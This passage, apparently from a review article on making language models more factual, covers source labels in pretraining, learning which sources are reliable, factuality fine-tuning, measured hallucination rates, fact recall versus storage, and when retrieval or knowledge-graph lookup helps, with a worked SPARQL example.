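The marker was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. Nothing in the training text defined the token as meaning "useful", but the model could learn this during training because only the marked text was about people who appeared repeatedly. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

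The junk here was useless but not false, since it never contradicted the useful biographies. The result therefore applies to obscure facts, such as the birthdays in the last section, and has little to do with popular myths. When the junk seven eighths came from only 1,000 people, whose facts the model saw many times, the model's capacity for the useful facts stayed the same. Popular myths are repetitive in the same way, so they probably take up very little room in a model, but they are a problem because the model learns them.

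### Web addresses as labels

Gao and colleagues put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document in a training set of real web pages. A page about Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple, may be a biography or a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and ordinary training presents both in the same way. With the address $c$ added, the model predicts each token from the address as well as the preceding tokens, with probability $p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. The rest of the training was unchanged.

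They included the addresses for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 on the ten tests when used without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way.

With both stages, the average score was 56.7. The labelled version reached that score with 160 billion training tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion that ordinary training needed. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but scores on three of the other tests fell slightly.

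The labels seem to help by grouping related documents, even when they don't identify the site. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org might become "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average was again 56.7. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns which groups contain useful facts, as it apparently did with Allen-Zhu and Li's marker, or whether the groups just help it organise what it learns.

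Work on quality labels has not settled the question either. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported that web addresses sped up training, so that 60 billion tokens gave the same results as 100 billion without them, while quality scores and topics made no noticeable difference. Fan and colleagues later found that quality scores did help if they were at least ten times finer, but that coarse scores with only three levels still had no effect. This fits the idea that many small groups are better than a few large ones. However, all the pages came from FineWeb-Edu, which had already removed pages that scored below 3, so the coarse labels could only separate good pages from slightly better ones.

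Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. For some models, half of the training strings had labels that partly or fully identified the grammar. Each model then had to continue unlabelled strings correctly. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 7% for one trained with three labels per labelled string and 0% for one trained with all five. Given 25 symbols, the scores were 82%, 88% and 83%. Because the labels had identified the grammar during training, the models were worse at working it out from a few symbols.

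This matters for closed-book questions, which are usually short. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues gave their models five solved examples before each question, and *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did the same. Those examples make the prompt long and give the model far more clues about what sort of text should follow than a user's question such as "Where was Marie Curie born?" does on its own. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through.

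A user can also put a label in the prompt. On a common-sense test with no solved examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, could raise scores. That presumably works only if the model learned real addresses, because a random string contains no meaningful words. The tests were multiple-choice, so they do not show that an address suggesting factual content stops a model from inventing facts such as a birthday.

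Labels are more obviously useful when the right answer depends on the place. For example, the school year starts at different times in the United States and Australia, and web text contains both answers. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without labels giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked the same question for two countries, naming the country in each prompt, and measured how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both. Labels in training raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion weights and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion, so the larger size helped far more than the labels did.

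*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion weights whose developers put the content type (such as book, paper or web), language, domain and source in front of each training document. The base model answered 31.6% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of facts, compared with 27.0% for a DeepSeek model more than three times its size. The labels may have contributed to the higher score, but the developers report no version trained without them.

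### Learning which sources are reliable

A label would be more valuable if a model learned more from documents whose source had been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained in two stages:

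1. The model saw definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as its source. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the unreliable source never did.
2. The model saw new definitions from both sources, with no questions or answers. The researchers then asked about the new aliases.

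The model answered better about aliases that the reliable source had defined than about those the unreliable source had defined, which indicates that the source affected how well it learned in the second stage. In the paper's illustration, the reliable source defines one alias as Darwin and the unreliable source defines "qwe" as Curie. When asked what qwe did, the model answers "King" instead of "Scientist".

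The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights, and it grew with model size and as the sources became more consistently right or wrong. When a source's label predicted its accuracy 95% of the time, the model relied more on the label than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. So it would sometimes follow a usually reliable source even where the other training text contradicted that source.

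Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how training changes the weights. After the first stage, an update that makes a reliable definition more probable also tends to make the answers to related questions more probable. An update on an unreliable definition has less of this effect. Their measurements supported this explanation, but they do not consider it settled.

Strangely, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. And when asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new label than on those from the reliable source. If it had learned only that one source was reliable and the other was not, its results for a new label should have fallen between the two.

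A 2023 experiment with GPT-3 used two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also repeated one of the two descriptions without naming an outlet. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the repeated descriptions always matched TechNews, 98% of the model's answers did too. This fell to 92% when 75% of the repeated descriptions matched TechNews, and to 60% when half did. These effects are much larger, but the task was easier because the model only had to repeat a description. It could have learned to repeat what TechNews said without treating TechNews as more truthful.

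Both experiments used small artificial datasets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave a test on realistic training data to later work. The closest larger-scale evidence points the other way. Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-weight model learned plausible falsehoods about equally well whichever institutions the documents named, and despite disclaimers. Both findings can be right, because thousands of answers in the same training run established the source's reliability in Krasheninnikov's experiment, while the institutions' names had no such record in Slocum's.

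Ordinary pretraining does little to help a model build such a record. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models train on documents mixed together without source information, and rarely see several documents on one subject together. They must therefore tell sources apart mainly by style, which is easy to imitate. The paper suggests training with source labels as a possible remedy.

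Models pick up the reputations of well-known outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), the way models that read both text and images treated eight news outlets correlated with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources, although the models made some clear misjudgements. But a model could learn from articles about an outlet that it is unreliable and still absorb what the outlet published. The Learn2Discern benchmark, described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), separates misjudging a source from judging it correctly but failing to act on that judgement. Asking a model to rate its sources therefore won't show how much it has learned from each of them.

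### Fine-tuning on accurate text

Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pretraining, and the obvious way to make a model more factual is to fine-tune it on well-checked human writing. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that this was not the best choice. The researchers took three open models of about 7 billion weights and built several training sets for each:

1. They started either with Wikipedia text or with the model's own answers to requests such as "Give me a biography of George Washington."
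2. They split each text into single claims.
3. They removed doubtful claims in one of two ways. An *external* filter checked each claim against Wikipedia. An *internal* filter relied on a probe of the model's internal activity, as in the last section.
4. Another model joined the remaining claims into a new text. If none were left, the training answer became an apology for not knowing.

They then asked for biographies of other people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

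| Fine-tuning text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

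The training set that gave the best result, the model's own answers with an internal filter, was less accurate than Wikipedia. It probably worked best because it matched what the model had already learned. Training on true statements that a model has no information about teaches it to state things it has no information about, so it makes something up when it is asked about a new name. On book and film plots, training on human-written text made two of the models worse. The share of Llama-2's claims that were supported fell from 47.4% to 25.8%.

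Keeping claims at random brought nearly the same improvement as Wikipedia, even though random selection can't make text more accurate. Much of the gain from Wikipedia may therefore come from the models giving shorter answers and declining more often. The researchers kept the training texts short to make the comparison fair, and the models learned to write briefly.

The gain in accuracy comes with a loss of detail. The original Mistral model made about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography. The best version made about 8 supported claims and 2 or 3 unsupported ones, and declined nearly a third of requests. That is better for someone who can't check the answers, but the model has not learned any new facts about the people it describes. A claim counts as supported only if the Wikipedia article supports it, so a true claim that the article omits counts as an error.

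The internal filter also depends partly on outside sources, because the researchers needed a few hundred examples already labelled by the external filter to train the probe. Once trained, the probe relies only on the model's internal activity, and Slocum and colleagues' probes mostly classified implanted falsehoods as true. This method should help with the invented birthdays from the last section, but it is unlikely to help with a myth the model has learned well.

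### Recording claims as things people said

The methods so far leave the wording of training sentences unchanged, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose rewriting nearly all of them. They want to build a system called Scientist AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. They worry that a model trained to continue human text will imitate human aims and mistakes as well as human knowledge.

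Before training, a program would turn every source into records of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A *communication act* is a record that someone said something, with the speaker, place and date. Anything that does not clearly qualify as an observation becomes a communication act. Even "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" can become true records this way, because it can be true that a certain person said them.

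The paper's main example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society, whose members explain gravity by saying that a flat Earth is rising. Its list of frequently asked questions says: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." Ordinary training would make a model slightly more likely to repeat this. In the proposed system:

1. The program records that the Flat Earth Society's page stated this in 2025. The record is true whatever the Earth is doing.
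2. A component called the *Explainer* suggests possible reasons why the society said it. One of them must always be that the claim is true. Others might be that the society needs a substitute for gravity, or that it copied the claim from an older text.
3. The *Predictor* estimates how probable each of these hidden statements is. Training adjusts the estimates so that together they account for all the records, including measurements and what other people have said.
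4. A user can then ask either whether the society said it or whether it is true, and get a different probability for each.

The truth of the claim is a *latent variable*, something the system never observes directly and has to infer. Bayes' rule shows how much the record should matter. If $x$ is the claim and $c$ is the record that the society made it, then

$$\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(\text{not } x \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c \mid \text{not } x)} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not } x)}.$$

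A flat-Earth society would publish this sentence whether or not it was true, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the record hardly changes the odds. If a laboratory would be 100 times more likely to report a result when it is true than when it is false, its report multiplies the odds by 100. The source's reliability is directly part of the calculation, and the system can infer it from the rest of the data.

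The training text could still include fiction and opinion. For example, a line from a Sherlock Holmes story could be presented as something Arthur Conan Doyle wrote. Bengio and colleagues argue that this rewriting loses no information and that one could in principle still recover ordinary next-token predictions from the result, though they say they have not tested this.

One objection in the paper is that statements in factual form would be rare outside mathematics and science. Nearly all records about history or politics would be worded as somebody's claim. A system trained on hardly any plain statements of fact about politics may not treat a question in that form as a question about the world, and might instead report what people usually say.

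Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to include "the claim is true" whenever someone asserts something, so the Predictor trains on factual statements about every subject. They also expect such statements to be favoured as explanations because each can account for many pieces of text. Thousands of pages in many languages say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the simplest explanation for all of them is that she was born there.

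This works well for Curie, but a popular misconception also appears on thousands of pages, and people copying one another is just as simple an explanation for those pages. The system has to prefer that explanation for myths but not for facts. It can do so where measurements or other well-supported statements conflict with the myth, as they do for the flat Earth, but there may be no such evidence against a disputed historical anecdote. Bengio and colleagues say their reply rests on assumptions that need testing, for example by checking whether the system gives consistent answers when someone paraphrases or translates a claim.

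The paper specifies what the rewriting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The algorithm would have to recognise who is speaking, whether a sentence is a claim, a joke or a line of dialogue, and whether a number is a measurement or a report of one. Its designers would also have to decide which scientific statements count as established. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, but says elsewhere that the system should treat communicated scientific theories as things people have said.

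The computing required could also be considerable. Gao and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours to have a language model write a two- or three-word topic for each training document, roughly as much as they used to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Rewriting every sentence would take much longer.

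## Deciding when memory is enough and when to look things up

Most people who use a language model can't control its training, but they can decide whether to accept an answer from memory or have the system look something up first. Looking everything up takes time and money, and an unhelpful passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The choice depends on how often the model's memory fails, which questions it fails on, and whether there is any sign when it does.

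### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a closed-book test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes results as new ones come out. The test counts right answers and also measures how often a model guesses. The current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this *hallucination rate* as

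$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

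| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% | October 2026 |

A system built on Gemini 4 Argon could answer from memory first and search only when the model declines to answer. This would work badly with GPT-6.2 Astra. When that model doesn't know the answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining, so the system wouldn't search.

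The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining on the questions it doesn't get right. It is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on 59% of the other 300. That makes 177 wrong answers, about a fifth of all the answers it gives. A second model gets 300 right and guesses on 30% of the other 700. Its hallucination rate is about half as high, but it gives 210 wrong answers, about two fifths of its total. GPT-6.2 Astra is more like the first model, since only Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher share of right answers. A model can also have a low rate because it declines nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and it presumably can't answer many of the questions.

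Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the results page. Its net score, which adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, is 67. If that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or half-answers the other 9%. Even the model with the best recall would then be guessing on more than half of the questions it misses.

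Progress has been fast but uneven. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but on a different set of questions, because Artificial Analysis has since removed those that had become too easy. Removing them should have changed the rate little, since it excludes questions a model answers correctly, so some of the increase may be real.

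### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Models do worse on facts that few people write about. Alex Mallen and colleagues studied this in 2023 with PopQA, a set of questions about people and things whose popularity they measured by Wikipedia page views. Researchers usually took failures on rare facts to mean that a model had not stored them. That suggests a simple rule of relying on memory for popular subjects and looking up the rest.

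The rule still works fairly well, but the explanation behind it looks out of date. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether 13 models had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall it. One of the facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test storage, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words that did not contain the answer. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they left out that text and asked four short questions. Two asked where Oasis first played and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, all worded differently. The model passed only if it answered each question correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

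GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, the strongest models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for popular and rare subjects were:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

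Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how Calderon and colleagues defined them. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds on one of two tasks, with plenty of context, but passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. They tried to pick facts that nobody could guess from the context, but the models probably still guessed some. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on, whereas a hospital's own guidelines or a company's price list may never have been in the training text.

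Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Models can evidently recognize answers that they can't produce without seeing the options, so a multiple-choice score may overstate how well a model will answer the same questions in ordinary use.

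The storage test also implies that a retrieved passage can help a model recall an answer the passage doesn't contain. An article about Oasis that never mentions the Boardwalk could do this, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that retrieval had supplied the fact.

### Why reasoning helps with simple questions

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the reasoning-trained models in Calderon and colleagues' study had failed to recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they had not stored. It is a little surprising that reasoning helps, because a question such as where Oasis first played doesn't require working anything out.

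Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They first replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2% with this filler, up from 20.6% without reasoning. The filler carried no information, so the gain must have come from the extra computation a model does as it processes more text. On these questions, the benefit shrank once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

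The content of the reasoning helps too. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list with the statement about the tenth king removed, and it still answered correctly. Filler of the same length did not help in this case.

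This works like a retrieval system that searches the model's own memory, and like any search, it can bring back bad material. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of reasoning against the web. On the hard questions, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Some of this gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

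It makes sense to turn reasoning on before concluding that a model lacks a fact. Reasoning won't recover facts the model never stored, such as a birthday that appeared on one web page. Even after selecting reasoning chains whose facts were all correct, Gekhman and colleagues estimated an accuracy of only 31.3% on the hard questions.

### Using the model's own signals to decide

Popularity is a rough guide, and a system can't always measure it. A more direct approach would be to search only when the model shows signs of doubt. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, compared 18 ways to spot false claims without a search, mostly using three small open models. Their main score is the chance that a method rates a false claim as more doubtful than a true one, so guessing would score 50%.

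| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the claim's wording | 68.8% |
| Asking the model to rate the claim | 72.0% |
| INTRA, a probe of the model's internal activity | 73.3% |
| Asking the model to rate the claim after a web search | 77.5% |
| Asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model, with no search | 84.0% |

INTRA scored fairly close to the web search in about a twentieth of the time. Still, its score of 73.3% means it misorders more than a quarter of such pairs, so a system that used it to decide when to search would skip many searches it needed.

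Probability was least useful for the rarest subjects, where a search would probably help most. Asking the model for a rating worked better for those subjects, but up to 58% of non-English requests ended in a refusal or something similar. GPT-4.1's result suggests that a better model may help more than a more sophisticated signal, although Vazhentsev and colleagues could not run INTRA on it because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

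### A clinical comparison of memory and a graph

Tools that look things up can do worse than general models, even in medicine, where errors are serious and good references exist. In *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues found that three leading general models beat two clinical tools that use retrieval. The tests covered medical exam questions, answers graded against doctors' criteria, and real queries from clinicians. The clinical tools did no better than a search engine's AI summary.

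This doesn't show that retrieval made the clinical tools worse. Each tool combines a model, a search system, documents and instructions, and any of these could explain a lower score. Isolating the effect of retrieval requires running the same model with and without it.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, did this with a knowledge graph. They used PrimeKG, a public graph that links drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and four OpenAI models from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. Across their experiments they compared six ways of answering:

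| Method | How it works | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model answers with no source | All tests |
| Nearby triples | A program finds graph entries similar to the question and puts the triples around them in the prompt | Exam questions |
| Written query | GPT-4.1 writes a graph query and can correct it twice, and the answering model receives the results | Exam questions, invented facts, mixed set, new drugs |
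| Direct lookup | A fixed program queries the graph and picks the matching option, with no language model | Mixed set, new drugs |
| Text | The passage that contains the answer goes straight into the prompt | Invented facts in documents |
| Extract and store | A model turns each passage into triples once, and later questions go to the graph | Invented facts in documents |

The exam questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The graph made almost no difference:

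| Model | Memory | Nearby triples | Written query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

No change was larger than 3.4 points, and across two full runs none exceeded 5.5. Each score has a margin of error of 4 to 7 points either way because each test had only 150 to 200 questions, so the graph could have helped or harmed by a few points undetected. An eight-question pilot had shown changes ranging from a 25-point gain for weak models to a 12.5-point loss for strong ones, but this pattern disappeared in the larger test.

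Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, put them in a graph, and wrote multiple-choice questions that the graph could answer. From memory, the models scored 21–23%, about the same as guessing among four options. With written queries, they scored 98.7–100%.

The mixed set had 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease and 80 invented ones. All four models scored 100% on the textbook facts with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored 22.5–32.5% from memory and 100% with the graph. Direct lookup also scored 100% on both groups, so the language model didn't improve accuracy on questions this simple.

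Plain text worked equally well in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test. For 40 more invented facts, they put the answers only in documents and asked two questions about each fact. Answering from memory scored 20%, while plain text and extract-and-store both scored 100%. Plain text needed 80 language model calls and extract-and-store needed 40, because it answered the second question about each fact from the graph. That saving disappears if people ask about most facts only once. The plain text test also skipped the hardest part of retrieval, finding the right passage, because the researchers supplied it.

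### New facts that a model can still get right

The invented facts are new by design, but a model may still be able to answer questions about recent real facts from memory. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The models answered correctly from memory about 84% of the time.

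The models could have guessed many of the answers from the drugs' names. Drug names follow international conventions, and the ending often shows what kind of drug it is. For instance, "-penem" suggests an antibiotic and "-trelvir" suggests a COVID antiviral. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer but whose name doesn't hint at that use. The models got it right from memory once in 12 attempts, while direct lookup and written queries both found the answer.

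The models may also have seen some of these drugs in training, even if the drugs were approved after training ended, because researchers often publish trials years before approval. That could help explain why the models answered correctly about 83% of the time for tividenofusp alfa, a treatment for Hunter syndrome whose name also gives fairly little hint of what it treats. Approval dates alone are a poor way to decide which questions need a lookup. Because these were multiple-choice questions, a model could also reach the answer by ruling out the other drugs, which it couldn't do if a doctor asked an open question.

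### How far the clinical results go

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when a model lacks the deciding fact and can't infer it. Their results for invented facts support half of this conclusion. As expected, giving a model the answer works extremely well when it has no information about the subject.

The explanation given for the MedQA result, that the models had already learned what is in PrimeKG, is weaker. It is plausible for GPT-5.2, which had little room to improve. But GPT-4.1 nano got nearly 29% of the questions wrong, and the graph barely helped it. Either the graph didn't supply the facts needed to answer those questions, or the model couldn't apply them to the patient described. The written queries returned something 82% of the time, but the results, even if true, may not have been relevant to the question.

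The study also tested only textbook facts that the models answered perfectly and invented facts that they could never have seen. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that many real questions are about facts that a model has stored but can't reliably recall. A lookup could well help with those questions, so the "only" in the paper's title is too strong.

Both authors work for samyama.ai, which makes the graph software they tested. This is less of a concern for the MedQA result, which does little to promote their product. It matters more for their advice to use graphs for private and recent data, because they have not yet tested that on a real private medical graph. They also did not compare the graph with text on MedQA, so the study gives no reason to prefer a graph to ordinary documents.

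Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to reproduce Vishwanath and colleagues' scores, and their results are a reason to be careful with benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on MedQA, below the 94.2% in the original. The original also reported 88 on HealthBench, a test graded against doctors' criteria, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could get near that score only on an easier subset. On the full test, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5, and even the benchmark's own ideal answers scored about 47.

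### Known and new questions in the same workload

Most real systems get a mixture of questions, so the benefit of a lookup depends heavily on how many of them are new to the model. Take GPT-5.2 on the mixed set, where it scored 100% on known facts and 31.2% on new ones. If a share $p$ of questions is new, its accuracy from memory is

$$100(1-p) + 31.2p,$$

and a perfect lookup would add $68.8p$ points.

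| Share of questions that are new | Accuracy from memory | Gain from a perfect lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 3.4 points |
| 20% | 86.2% | 13.8 points |
| 50% | 65.6% | 34.4 points |

A public benchmark is likely to resemble the first row, and a test with a margin of 4 to 7 points could easily miss a gain of 3.4 points. The same system might help very little with questions about well-known drugs but be essential for questions about one hospital's stock.

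The 31.2% comes mostly from lucky guesses among four options. On open questions, the model would get almost none of the new facts right, and the gains would be closer to 5 and 50 points.

Real lookups also get some questions wrong that memory would have got right. Suppose lookups answer every new question correctly. If 5% of questions are new, the whole gain is gone once lookups cause errors on about 3.6% of the known questions. If half are new, that figure rises to 68.8%. This is a good reason to look up only certain kinds of question when new ones are rare, and to look up everything when they are common.

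### A test to run before choosing

A hospital or a law firm can run a small test to find out what share of its own questions is new to a model. The test needs little more than a list of questions and someone to mark the answers. None of these studies can provide that figure for a particular organization.

1. Collect about 200 questions that people really ask, and have someone verify the answers. Keep them open-ended. Sort them into groups, such as widely published, obscure, recent and private, and note how common each group is in everyday use.
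2. **Memory:** Ask each question several times with no source and with reasoning on. Allow "I don't know", and count right, wrong and declined answers separately.
3. **Text:** Ask again with the passages that the search system finds, then once more with the right passage chosen by hand.
4. **Graph:** Do the same with triples, first from the system's own queries and then chosen by hand.
5. **Direct lookup:** For questions with a fixed form, such as "What is the maximum dose of this drug?", have a program fetch the value without a language model.
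6. As a control, delete the answer from the hand-picked passages and ask again.

It is best to compare the methods within each group of questions, using the same model throughout. An overall average would hide a large gain on private questions if most of the test questions were easy ones about familiar topics such as aspirin.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Memory is nearly always right | Skip the lookup for that group, unless readers need a source to check |
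| The hand-picked passage works but the search results don't | Improve the search before changing the model |
| The right passage works but the right triples don't | Use text, because the triples probably leave out something the question needs |
| Direct lookup does as well as the model | Use the lookup alone for those questions |
| The passage helps even with the answer deleted | Be suspicious of the citations, because the model is answering from memory |

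It also helps to count how many answers each method fixed and how many it spoiled. Suppose looking up text fixes 14 of the 200 answers and spoils 6. That is a net gain of 4 percentage points, but 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine, so it would be worth adding more questions before paying for a search system. If 13 of the 14 fixes are in the private group and all 6 spoiled answers are about well-known facts, the sensible next step is to test looking up only the private questions, using a fresh set.

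## Answering from a curated knowledge graph

A curated knowledge graph can return the exact record that answers a question, but a program first has to translate the question into the graph's terms. Many mistakes happen in this translation, and some produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

### From a question to a cited record

Suppose someone asks, "Which country is Marie Curie's birthplace in today?" The answer takes two triples:

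- (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, country, Poland)

A system can find it like this:

1. Pick out what the question names. Here that is only "Marie Curie". The words "birthplace" and "country" point to relations.
2. Search the graph for matching entries and compare their descriptions. Q7186 is the scientist, but there is also a British charity called Marie Curie. The relations are P19 (place of birth) and P17 (country).
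3. Write a query that joins the two triples through the unknown city.
4. Run the query.
5. Repair it if it fails. An error message usually means faulty syntax. An empty result may mean a wrong item, a wrong relation or a missing fact, so the system should check which relations the item really has before trying again. It also needs a limit on attempts.
6. Turn the returned rows into a sentence.
7. Attach the identifiers of the records as the citation.

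The query for this question is:

```
SELECT ?city ?country WHERE {
  wd:Q7186 wdt:P19 ?city .
  ?city wdt:P17 ?country .
}
```

The database returns Q270 and Q36, whose labels are Warsaw and Poland. The system can then write "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, which is now in Poland" and cite two statements, P19 on Q7186 and P17 on Q270. It needs both because the birthplace statement gives only the city. Keeping the query as well lets a reader run it again.

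### Three ways to divide the work

In the most flexible design, a language model writes the query. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) describes a system in which the model can search for items, look up an item's relations, see examples of a relation in use, run a query, or stop. It can also run part of a query, look at the result and revise. The database does any counting or comparing, which is an advantage for questions such as "How many?"

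Answering questions from a knowledge graph is still hard for models. In *Agentic SPARQL* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered 42–45% of questions on a benchmark with data spread over several databases, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered about 13%. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.5 model calls and 9 database queries per run. Newer models may well do better.

In the second design, the model searches the graph step by step. It starts at an entity from the question, looks at the neighbours, keeps the few most promising ones and repeats from those until it decides it can answer. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph are well-known examples.

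The walk can discard entries needed for a complete answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, describe a user who wants a list of American directors who have worked with a winner of the Oscar for Best Actor. The graph lists 97 winners. A walk that keeps three of them loses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some entries also lack a readable name. Adrien Brody, for example, appears only as a code, so the model can't identify him as worth keeping.

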